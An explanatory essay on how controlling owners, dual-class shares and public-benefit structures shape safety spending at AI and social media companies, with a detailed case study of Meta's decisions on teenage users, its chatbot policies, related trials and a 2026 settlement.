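# Owners' incentives and harm prevention at AI and social media companies

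## Who controls AI and social media companies, and when preventing harm pays

Companies that build AI models or run social media platforms spend some money on preventing harm. They test models before release, employ people to write and enforce rules against abuse (work the industry calls trust and safety), and occasionally delay or withdraw a product. The law determines only a small part of this spending, and whoever controls the company decides the rest. Much of the harm falls on other people, such as a woman who has never used a platform and finds faked nude pictures of herself on it. Economists call this an externality, a cost of a company's activity that falls on people other than the company and its customers.

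Externalities are an old problem, and coal-fired power stations create them too. AI and social media companies are unusual in how few people control them. At several of the largest, one or two founders can outvote all the other shareholders combined. Two leading AI labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, have instead given bodies with a public mission some or all of the power to choose directors.

### Shares, votes and boards

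A share normally carries a claim on the company's value and a vote. Shareholders elect the board of directors, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the biggest decisions. If every share has one vote, a person can control the company only by owning about half of it or persuading the people who do.

Dual-class shares let people hold a larger share of a company's votes than of its value. Some shares carry more votes than others, usually so that founders can keep control after selling most of the company to the public. Often the founders' Class B shares carry ten votes each and the public's Class A shares carry one. Whoever holds all the Class B shares can then outvote everyone else with just over one-eleventh of the company, about 9%. A person or small group with enough votes to decide a company's course is its controlling owner, whatever share of its value they own.

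Dual-class share structures have become more common. Of all companies that listed on American stock markets in 2025, 41% had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, it was 15 of 31. The figures come from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, and are cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

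Directors, whoever elects them, owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for those they serve, normally the company and its shareholders. In practice, this duty rarely stops a board from putting safety ahead of profit, though people often assume it does. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, by the legal scholar Gad Weiss, explains how the duty works in Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies. Directors there may spend on safety if they believe that unsafe products are bad for business in the long run, a condition that is easy to meet. If shareholders sue, the business judgment rule stops courts from second-guessing directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest. The shareholders would have to show bad faith, or a decision so wasteful as to be irrational. Ordinary corporate law therefore gives boards wide discretion over safety,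 and careless boards have nearly as much of it as cautious ones.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Under Delaware's statute, they must also weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both PBCs. The duty is weak, since a director satisfies it with any informed and disinterested decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Only shareholders above a minimum stake can sue to enforce the balance, and Weiss knows of no reported Delaware case in which any have tried. People injured by the product have no claim under the statute.

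Benefit corporation status is also weak protection against a controlling owner who can cancel it. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, Elon Musk's lab xAI became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in April 2023 and quietly gave up the status in May 2024. A year later, it was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation.

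### Who holds control

| Company | Who controls it | Votes | Economic stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta (Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp) | Mark Zuckerberg, founder and chief executive | About 61% | About 13% |
| SpaceX (owner of X and xAI) | Elon Musk, founder and chief executive | 85.1% in May 2026, before the planned listing | About 42% in April 2026 |
| Telegram | Pavel Durov, founder and chief executive, reportedly the sole owner | Private company, no stock market filing | Private company, no stock market filing |
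| Alphabet (Google, YouTube, Google DeepMind) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, founders | 52.7% together | Roughly 6% in ten-vote shares, plus any non-voting shares |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Appoints the for-profit company's directors | Worth about $130 billion in October 2025 |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, alongside a trust that elects most of the board | 50.1% for the founders, through one special share | Roughly 10% for the seven founders together, none for the trust |

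The Meta figures are based on share counts in Meta's report on its May 2026 annual meeting. By those counts, Class B shares make up about 13% of the company and carry about 61% of the votes. Zuckerberg holds most of them. According to PRI's shareholder proposal *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, he personally controls more than 61% of the votes.

Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that the social network X merged with xAI, that SpaceX then bought the combined company, and that Musk holds 85.1% of SpaceX's votes. A month earlier, The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) had put him at roughly 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity. His control is secure at either level. SpaceX tells investors in its prospectus that Musk will elect a majority of the board through his Class B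 shares alone, and the rest as well for as long as he has most of the combined vote.

### How much safety a company will buy

A simple model, of the kind economists use for accidents, shows when a company's own interest leads it to prevent harm. Suppose it spends an amount s on safety, and that h(s) is the harm to be expected after that spending. Some fraction of the harm, written λ (lambda), comes back to the company through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. A company that cares only about its own costs picks the s that minimises

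s + λh(s).

Society bears all of the harm, whoever it lands on, and would minimise

s + h(s).

The two agree only when λ is 1. For example, expected harm might be h(s) = 100e^(-s/10) million dollars when the company spends s million on prevention. With no spending, the expected harm is $100 million, and each further million spent removes a little less harm than the one before. The next million spent at level s prevents about 10e^(-s/10) million dollars of harm, and the company gains λ times that. It keeps spending until the gain from the next million falls to $1 million, which happens at s = 10 ln(10λ) and leaves an expected harm of 10/λ million dollars.

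| Share of harm that returns (λ) | Company's spending | Harm left | Spending plus harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23 | 10 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 50 | 57 |
| 0.1 or less | 0 | 100 | 100 |

With λ at 0.2, the company spends about 7 million where society would want 23 million, and it leaves five times as much harm. The company comes out about 8 million ahead, and other people lose about 32 million. With λ at 0.1, even the first million spent on safety brings back only a million, so the company spends nothing. This can happen even when nobody is malicious and the managers know exactly what h(s) looks like.

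The gains are also uneven. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the harm, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 removes only another 10. In this example, at least, outside pressure reduces harm most when a company pays for almost none of it, and a rough, partial penalty on such a company helps more than refining the penalties on others.

Liability is the most direct way to raise λ. If victims could always trace the harm and win full compensation, λ would be 1. If only one victim in five manages it, λ is 0.2, and courts would have to award five times the damage to bring it back to 1. Regulators can fine a company without waiting for a victim to sue, or they can require a minimum level of s whatever λ is. Advertisers raise λ because they can leave within days, though they care mostly about what appears beside their advertisements and much less about private messages. Business customers have contracts,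 lawyers and reputations of their own, so a bank that buys access to an AI model will ask hard questions about leaks and errors. Staff have the most influence where they are scarce. Weiss adds that bad publicity and looming lawsuits can cripple a young company, while a technology giant would survive them, which suggests that λ may fall as a company grows.

Other conditions lower λ. People harmed by a product they don't use cannot cancel it. Some harms are also hard to trace to a product. A court can connect a forged image to the tool that made it far more easily than a teenager's depression to a recommendation algorithm. And a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $100 billion causes a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, even a perfect liability system can collect only a tenth of the damage. That caps λ at 0.1 for a catastrophe of that size, the level at which spending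 stops in the example above.

A company can therefore be careful about one kind of harm, for which its λ is high, and careless about another, for which its λ is low. Public anger can push λ above 1 for a time, and the company then spends too much on preventing harm or holds back products that would have done more good than harm.

### Competition

Safety work takes time as well as money, so a company with rivals can lose sales by doing it. Suppose each million spent on safety also loses the company half a million in sales to a faster competitor. Each unit of safety spending then costs the company 1.5, and the company with λ at 0.2 cuts its spending from about 7 to about 3, leaving harm of 75. If it loses a full million in sales for each million spent, it spends nothing on safety.

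Nicholas Felstead (2025) makes the same point about frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. He grants that labs may have some profit motive to build safe systems if the market demands it or they fear costly regulation, but thinks fierce competition distorts the calculation.

The best-known formal version is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, in which case every team scores 0. Otherwise the winner scores 1 and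 each other team scores 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. An e of 0 means a team does not mind who wins, and an e of 1 means it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by a margin Δ and chooses a safety level s, the probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. The laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth just under s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The laggard therefore stays behind as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as possible without losing the race, so it chooses Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses safety of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead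 and enmity of 0.4, the chance falls to 50%. Two evenly matched teams take no precautions if they feel any enmity.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that adding teams can increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that the danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead has less reason to cut its precautions to the lowest level that would still let it win.

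Teams in this model cut corners even though a disaster would hurt them as much as anyone else. Liability does little to change this, since each team already stands to lose everything. A smaller prize for coming first would help, and so would an agreement among the teams. The model assumes a single finish line, whereas real labs release one AI system after another, with time to correct some mistakes in between. It fits best if the first lab to reach some level of capability will keep its lead for good.

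Felstead proposes that labs agree to test safety jointly, share incident reports and, in the extreme case, pause together when a model crosses a danger threshold. Labs worry that any of these agreements could raise problems under American antitrust law, because an agreement among competitors to hold back products can look like a cartel. Anthropic asked the US government in 2024 for guidance on what the law permits. Labs have gone ahead with the milder forms of cooperation, and OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in a 2025 pilot exercise.

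### Control without matching ownership

So far we have treated the company as a single decision-maker with a single set of finances, but a controlling owner with a small stake also has finances of his own.

An owner with 13% of a company's shares and most of the votes can gain from a decision that loses the company money. If the decision costs the company $300 million, his part of the loss is $39 million and the other shareholders bear the remaining $261 million. If it also brings him a private benefit that he values at $50 million, he comes out $11 million ahead and has the votes to push it through. He would have refused if he had owned the whole company. The private benefit need not be cash, and could be political favour, help for another business he owns, a larger audience, or the satisfaction of running the company according to his opinions.

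A small stake doesn't by itself weaken an owner's incentive to prevent harm. An owner who bears 13% of both the cost of safety and the fines would choose the same s as one who bears all of them, because the 13% cancels out. The gap between votes and ownership matters only when the owner has something at stake outside his shares.

An owner can also give up profit for reasons of conscience. Suppose the same owner, with his 13% stake, wants a safety measure that costs the company $300 million and never earns it back. His share of the cost is $39 million. If he values the result at $50 million, he will order it, and the other shareholders will pay the remaining $261 million. The harm-sharing model gives the same answer. If the owner attaches a personal weight w to each dollar of harm, on top of what it costs his shares, he behaves as if λ had risen by w divided by his ownership share. Starting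 from λ at 0.2, an owner with 13% needs a weight of only about 0.1 to choose the spending that is best for society, while a sole owner would need 0.8.

Control without ownership therefore magnifies the effect of whatever the owner privately cares about. The public benefit depends on the owner and on whether anyone can step in if he changes his mind.

### Should founders be safe from their investors?

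The usual case for protecting founders is that investors are impatient. A founder whom shareholders can remove may find it hard to hold back a profitable product because of a risk that might never materialise. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported, citing two people familiar with the plan, that Anthropic wanted extra founder votes to help insulate its leaders from outside shareholder pressure, which it is likely to face. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Anthropic is set to become the most valuable public benefit corporation, and to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

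Investors have not obviously suffered from such arrangements. Ritter has also compared the returns of technology companies that have listed since 1980 with those of similar stocks. According to Lichtenberg's report of the figures, the dual-class companies were ahead by roughly 19 percentage points three years after listing, and the single-class ones were 2.4 points behind. The extra votes may not have caused the higher returns, though, because founders can demand them when their company is exceptional but not when it is mediocre. Share prices also leave out most of the harm that companies do to other people.

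Musk has made a more limited case. In early 2024 he wrote that he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla before building it into a leader in AI and robotics. The article *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026) quotes his reason: "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can’t be overturned." That is a sensible standard, but his control of SpaceX far exceeds it. Only holders of Class B shares can vote him out as chief executive, chairman or director, and he controls those shares. Fortune (2026) describes a letter from fund overseers who objected that "as a mathematical matter" nobody can dismiss Musk unless he votes against himself. SpaceX also claims the status of a "controlled company", which exempts it from the stock exchange's rule that most directors be independent. Its shareholders may have to take disputes to arbitration rather than court,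 according to RTÉ's report on the filing.

Outside shareholders sometimes ask for more care than the controlling owner wants. ICCR's *Meta SEC Filing* (2026), which argues for a shareholder proposal about hate on Meta's platforms, calculates that a 2025 human-rights proposal won more than 46% of the votes cast by shareholders other than Zuckerberg. That figure is the campaigners' own calculation, and it is short of a majority. At Alphabet's June 2026 meeting, a proposal for one vote per share got 31% of the total vote and, by one estimate, about 96% excluding insiders' votes. It failed, as did the nine other shareholder proposals on the ballot.

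Giving investors more power would fix less than its supporters hope. Ordinary shareholders would stop an owner from spending $300 million of the company's money for a private benefit of $50 million. But they bear only the part of the harm that comes back to the company, so on purely financial grounds they too would choose to spend 7 rather than 23 on safety. Funds that own shares across the whole economy have a somewhat broader interest, because harm by one company can hurt the others they hold. The public still depends on someone other than shareholders to prevent the remaining harm.

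### Weiss on investors, partners and founders

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to put such an outsider inside the company. Weiss uses the term "aligned structuring" for this approach, in which a startup divides control and profits in a way meant to put the public interest ahead of returns. The central figure is a mission guardian (Weiss's term is "alignment steward"), a director or trustee whom investors do not appoint and who is allowed to put the company's mission above profit. Weiss doubts that the arrangement works reliably, mainly because formal votes are only one source of power in a startup, and often a minor one.

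Investors have power over startups because they supply the money. Venture capitalists, the funds that finance young companies, pay it out in rounds, so a startup that is running out of cash has to listen to them. If existing investors refuse to continue, others will suspect that they know of a problem. Corporate partners such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon supply computing power as well as money, and many of them want something other than a return on their shares, such as early access to the technology or a large customer for their cloud business. Deals involving corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the capital that went into generative AI startups in 2023, up to mid-October. Founders have power because of their knowledge and following, and one who threatens to leave can endanger the company as much as an investor who stops funding it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and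 took him back five days later under combined pressure from founder, staff and investors.

Weiss considers how an investor's threat affects a perfectly public-spirited guardian. A startup has a product worth V to society, and a safety feature would add 10 to that value but lower profits. The investor threatens to cut off funding, which would close the company, unless it releases the product at once. If V is 5, the guardian would like to add the feature and release a product worth 15. Under the threat, he releases it without the feature, because 5 is better than the zero society would get if the company closed. Society loses 10. If V is −5, he lets the company close rather than release a harmful product, and society loses the 5 that a safe version would have been worth. If V is −15, the product would do net harm even with the feature, so the threat makes no difference. Even a guardian who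 is neither corrupt nor weak can therefore give way. One who always refused would be immune to the pressure but would deprive the public of worthwhile products.

The example assumes that the investor would carry out the threat. Closing the company would also destroy the investor's stake, and an investor might never threaten a guardian known for refusing. Much depends on whether the startup can get money and computing power elsewhere, and Weiss accepts that guardians do better when it can.

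He is no more hopeful about limits on profit, which OpenAI used for some years. A corporate partner that mostly wants the technology will not care about a cap on its dividends. A cap can even turn an investor against safety. Suppose an investor's half of a company is worth $50 million, which is the most he is allowed to keep. A safety feature has an even chance of raising the value of his half to $60 million or lowering it to $45 million. Without the cap, he would gain $2.5 million on average and vote for the feature. With the cap, he keeps none of the increase, so he loses $2.5 million on average and votes against it unless his conscience outweighs the money.

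Outside directors with no financial interest in a company have one less reason to make bad decisions, but they can still make honest mistakes. They will rarely understand a new model as well as the people who spent years building it, and a suspicious director may block something harmless because the founders who call it safe also profit from it. Weiss thinks the importance of technical understanding varies with the product, because judging whether a complex system might escape control takes technical skill, while judging what a simple recommendation system does to a culture takes knowledge of society, in which founders have no special expertise.

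These structures also cost money to adopt, since investors who give up control want a lower price in return. Famous startups can have enough bargaining power to adopt them anyway. Anthropic raised $580 million in its second major funding round, in 2022, when the median for that stage was $23 million. But bargaining power changes over time. As OpenAI needed more capital, Weiss writes, its investors reportedly became more vocal about its structure and pushed for larger and larger departures from the original nonprofit.

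## Meta: teenagers on Instagram and chatbots that talk to minors

Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it usually makes more money when people spend longer on Facebook and Instagram. Its controlling owner, Mark Zuckerberg, also runs the company and chairs its board. Since 2023, lawsuits by American states have made public many internal emails and chats in which Meta staff asked for stronger protection for teenagers. Zuckerberg himself answered several of these requests.

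Arturo Béjar was an engineering director at Meta from 2009 to 2015 and studied teenagers' well-being there as a contractor from 2019 to 2021. In August 2026 he told a federal jury in Oakland that design changes happened only if Zuckerberg ordered them. "If Mark makes something a priority, mountains move in months," he said, according to Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026). Under cross-examination he acknowledged that he had not worked directly with Zuckerberg as a contractor, and that Meta employs hundreds of people on safety. Béjar has testified against Meta at four trials, so the company's own documents are stronger evidence than his opinion of its chief executive.

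### Cosmetic-surgery filters

In 2019 Instagram temporarily banned face filters for photos and videos that imitate cosmetic surgery, after critics warned that the filters made young people unhappy with their looks. Margaret Stewart, a vice president whose job included responsible innovation, proposed making the ban permanent, and other senior staff agreed. According to Massachusetts's complaint against Meta, parts of which a court unsealed in November 2023, Zuckerberg refused in April 2020. He allegedly wrote that people clearly wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm. Stewart replied that she would support his decision but thought it was wrong given the risks.

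A former executive who oversaw responsible innovation gave a similar account to a Tennessee jury in 2026. According to Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*, she testified that Zuckerberg had dismissed her concerns about teenagers, but also that Meta's employees generally mean well on safety.

Zuckerberg does not deny making the decision. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, he defended it as a matter of free expression and called a ban overbearing. He said Instagram would let people use such filters but would not make or recommend them itself. Meta also says it bans filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery.

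Firm evidence about these filters was scarce in 2020, so Zuckerberg had some reason to ask for data. But he put the whole burden of proof on the people who wanted a ban, even though such harm is very hard to measure. Nobody can easily trace a girl's dislike of her own face to one filter, so Meta was unlikely to face much consequence for the harm.

### The break reminder

Instagram launched Take a Break in December 2021. The tool suggests a pause once a session passes a set length, and at first it worked only for people who switched it on. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's well-being team from April 2022 to February 2023, was assigned to measure how many teenagers used it. *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his testimony to the Oakland jury that roughly two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users took up Instagram's features against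 excessive use, and that fewer than 0.165% switched the reminder on and then took the break. A later review put the figure at 0.2%.

Someone at Instagram proposed turning the reminder on by default for all users. Volichenko testified that the company refused because staff feared large declines in its core metrics, though he described no measured loss. Several levels of management, he said, would have had to explain to their superiors why they were "tanking" the numbers. Managers whose bosses judge them on usage have reason enough to reject a feature that might reduce it, so the refusal he described would not have required an order from Zuckerberg.

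When Meta launched the tool, it announced a much more favorable figure, that more than 90% of the teenagers who set reminders in early tests had kept them on. Both figures can be true. If two teenagers in 1,000 use a feature and nearly all of them keep using it, the other 998 are unaffected. A parent who read the announcement could easily have thought the tool was popular.

The break tool was a key part of Meta's defence in Oakland. Béjar called it "designed to fail", because it was off by default and users could easily ignore it.

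Meta later made greater use of defaults. In January 2024 it announced that teenagers who spent more than 10 minutes on Instagram after 10 p.m. would automatically see a screen asking them to take a break (Fortune, 2024). In September 2024 it introduced Teen Accounts, which are private by default, restrict who can send messages, silence notifications overnight and suggest leaving the app after an hour. Meta said in April 2025 that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds had kept the default settings. This figure covers different features from the 0.2% figure, and users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings, but the contrast suggests that the default setting matters more than anything else about such a tool.

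Meta presents these measures as part of its own long-running effort. They also came after the states sued in October 2023, and some worked poorly. Béjar and a group of academics and child-safety organisations tested 47 of Instagram's safety features in 2025 and judged that 30 were missing or ineffective and that only eight worked as described. Meta said their report misrepresented its tools.

### Requests for more safety staff

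*How Mark Zuckerberg's Meta Failed Children on Safety, States Say* (Natasha Singer, 2024) uses documents from the states' cases to describe two requests for staff. One came in April 2019, when David Ginsberg, an executive working on well-being, asked Zuckerberg for 24 engineers, researchers and other staff to study and reduce loneliness and compulsive use. About a week later, Susan Li, now Meta's chief financial officer, told Ginsberg that the company would not fund the project because of staffing constraints. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, also declined to pay for it.

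In August 2021 Nick Clegg, who ran global affairs, wrote to Zuckerberg that the company needed to invest more in well-being and was falling behind on problems such as compulsive use, bullying and self-harm. Mosseri supported him. The states allege that Clegg received no answer for months and then sent a scaled-down request, and that Li again replied that staffing was too tight.

The company could easily have afforded 24 people in 2019. Even at half a million dollars each, they would have cost $12 million a year, and the company, which had about 45,000 employees, made a profit of about $18.5 billion that year. But engineers' time was scarce, and a project on compulsive use had to compete with projects that would increase use.

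Meta says that the states have chosen quotations that misrepresent its work. Zuckerberg told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 40,000 people at the company worked on safety and security, and that it had spent more than $20 billion on this work since 2016. Those totals cover every kind of moderation and security work. Removing a criminal's account costs wages but hardly affects how long other people use the app, whereas making the app less compelling also reduces Meta's audience. A company can therefore spend billions on removing criminals' accounts and still refuse a request for two dozen staff to make its app less compelling.

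Zuckerberg has sometimes accepted lower engagement. In early 2018 he told investors that Facebook was showing fewer viral videos and that changes of this sort had cut the time people spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day. He might have found that harder to announce if shareholders could have dismissed him.

### What Meta's chatbots could say to children

Meta also lets people talk to AI chatbots inside its apps, including characters with invented personalities. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters revealed that the company's internal rules allowed these chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to describe a child's attractiveness, but barred them from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, a document of more than 200 pages titled *GenAI: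 Content Risk Standards*.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It had deleted the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them, and a spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. Stone's description is hard to reconcile with the approvals, because the passages were the policy, or at least the written guidance that staff and contractors used to decide what the chatbots could say.

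Court documents that New Mexico filed in January 2026 describe Zuckerberg's role in Meta's chatbot policy. In early 2024 Ravi Sinha, who led child-safety policy, objected to chatbots that would play romantic characters under 18 for adult users. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed. According to a staff message from February 2024, Zuckerberg wanted to stop chatbots from having explicit romantic conversations with younger teenagers and to stop adults from using romantic characters under 18. According to a meeting summary from the same month, he also wanted rules less restrictive than those proposed, and wanted to present them as a matter of choice and non-censorship. In another message, an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that managers of the AI group had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

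Stone replied that New Mexico had chosen its quotations selectively and that the documents show Zuckerberg directing staff to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. The February message supports Stone's second claim. The documents are mostly second-hand accounts of what Zuckerberg wanted, but they are consistent with one another. He seems to have ruled out the worst conversations and rejected the wider precautions his safety staff recommended.

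Meta acted quickly after publication. Within two weeks, US Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation and 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies. By the end of August 2025, Meta was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers, and to avoid romantic talk with them. In October it announced the kind of parental controls that staff had allegedly sought 18 months earlier, including an option to block one-to-one chats with AI characters. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters while it built a new version, though teenagers could still use its general AI assistant.

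The speed was probably due in part to how easily people could understand the evidence. Reuters could quote a written rule, whereas arguments about Instagram and depression depend on statistics.

### Does Instagram harm teenagers?

Researchers disagree about how much social media harms the average teenager. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents in Britain and the United States and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

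Unhappy teenagers may spend more time on their phones, so experiments are better than surveys at separating cause from effect. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid American adults to leave one of the two platforms for the six weeks before the 2020 election, and compared them with people who left for only a week. Giving up Instagram improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.041 standard deviations, and giving up Facebook improved it by 0.060. Either change would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Instagram's effect was concentrated among women aged 18 to 24, and the study included nobody under 18.

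*Social Media and Mental Health*, by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022), studied Facebook's arrival at different American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. It found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, a modest amount. Christopher Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments on social media and could not distinguish their average effect from zero. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch object that many such experiments last a week or less and may mostly measure withdrawal. They also argue that a teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay, so experiments on individuals may miss the benefit of everyone using the apps less.

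A small average effect can hide serious harm to a minority. If Instagram lowered the well-being of one teenager in ten by half a standard deviation and didn't affect the rest, the average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations. Ine Beyens and colleagues (2020) found such variation when they questioned 63 Dutch adolescents several times a day for a week. After scrolling through social media, 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. The study was small and short, but it shows why an average is little help to a safety team deciding what to do for the teenagers who suffer most.

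The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 on leaked slides from Meta's own research, in which 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Meta replied that on 11 of 12 issues, teenage girls who were struggling were more likely to say Instagram helped than that it hurt. Both results rely on teenagers' opinions about what affected their feelings, and people often misjudge such causes. A 2021 survey that Béjar worked on is less prone to this problem because it asked about experiences. Among 13- to 15-year-olds on Instagram, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week, which is a harm whatever Instagram's average effect on mood.

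The leak changed one decision, Facebook's plan to build an Instagram for children. In May 2021, 44 attorneys general had urged the company to abandon the plan, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). Facebook kept working on it until September, then paused it less than two weeks after the Journal's articles.

Another dispute is whether heavy use amounts to addiction. In the Tennessee trial, a Meta safety executive said she could not rule out addiction to Instagram but had seen evidence only of "problematic use" (Law360, *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*). A former Facebook safety executive told the same jury that Meta's definition of problematic use is deficient and lacks data (Law360, *Meta's View Of 'Problematic Use' Has Holes, Ex-Exec Testifies*).

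Meta could supply better data than any outsider, but it has good commercial reasons not to. School districts alleged in a 2025 court filing that Meta had stopped an experiment called Project Mercury after people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta says it stopped the experiment because the method was flawed. In Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*, a senior analyst at the company argues that outsiders will misinterpret published research, as he believes they did after the 2021 leak. Lawsuits make the problem worse, because a company that studies harm produces evidence for the people suing it. Scientific American reports that the August 2026 settlement with the states is meant to address this by setting up a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online.

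### Verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million to a young woman who blamed Instagram and YouTube for damaging her mental health. Her lawsuit was a test case for thousands of similar claims. According to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*, the jurors did not find Zuckerberg credible as a witness. The verdict did not require either company to change its product. Meta said it would appeal. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

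New Mexico's case began as an investigation of sexual predators on Meta's platforms. In March, a jury there imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for misleading the public about safety, and Meta said it would appeal that verdict too. In August, the court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harm to young people, according to Scripps News' *Court orders Meta to pay $567 million to address kids' mental health* (2026). The total is $942 million, and Meta must also change its platforms within the state.

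Tennessee's trial was under way at the same time. Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits* reports that Meta opened its defence with the executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm, who testified that protecting children also protects the company's profits. That is partly true, since parents and advertisers dislike unsafe apps. But safety does not always increase profits, which is why the break reminder's effect on core metrics was a concern. Tennessee joined the wider settlement before the jury had finished hearing Meta's case.

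### The $17.1 billion settlement

Twenty-nine states sued Meta together in federal court in 2023, alleging that it had designed its apps to hook young people, misled the public about the risks and illegally collected data on children under 13. The trial of the first four states' claims opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, with Zuckerberg on the witness list. Meta settled eight days later, before he testified, and admitted no wrongdoing. The judge approved the deal the same day, after questioning the lawyers on its details and raising concerns about Meta's handling of attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

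The agreement extends beyond the original 29 states to 51 states and territories. Florida refused to join. Its attorney general called the deal a "weak payoff attempt" and promised a trial, Orlando Weekly reports.

Several of the terms reverse Meta's earlier decisions. The details are from PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

| Feature | Meta's earlier choice | Requirement for users under 18 |
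| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaks | Reminder that users had to switch on, from 2021 | Pauses by default after 60 and 90 minutes of daily use |
| Daily time | Reminder after an hour, from 2024 | Two-hour limit that only a parent can loosen |
| Night use | Screen suggesting a break, from 2024 | Block from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Cosmetic-surgery filters | Allowed but not recommended, from 2020 | Disabled |
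| Like counts | Users could choose to hide them, from 2021 | Hidden unless a parent agrees |

The two-hour limit covers all of Meta's platforms combined, excluding messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes. Teenagers can also choose a feed that shows posts from accounts they follow in chronological order. Most of the product changes are due by late February 2027, and the time limits then last for at least five years.

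Meta can apply limits to teenagers only if it knows which users are teenagers. Within a year, it must check users' ages by methods that meet set error rates. A method bought from another company may mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. Meta may also use its own methods, which have looser targets. An independent auditor reports to the states on Meta's compliance. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists many changes, but none of them concern chatbots.

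Meta will contribute at least $12.2 billion and could contribute up to $17.2 billion. The additional $5 billion depends on Snap, TikTok and YouTube accepting similar limits, and on the most profitable of them making matching payments. If they do, Meta's own limit on each app falls to an hour a day and its night block lengthens to nine hours. Meta has publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to join. That could cost Meta $5 billion, but it would stop teenagers from moving to a rival when Instagram locks them out.

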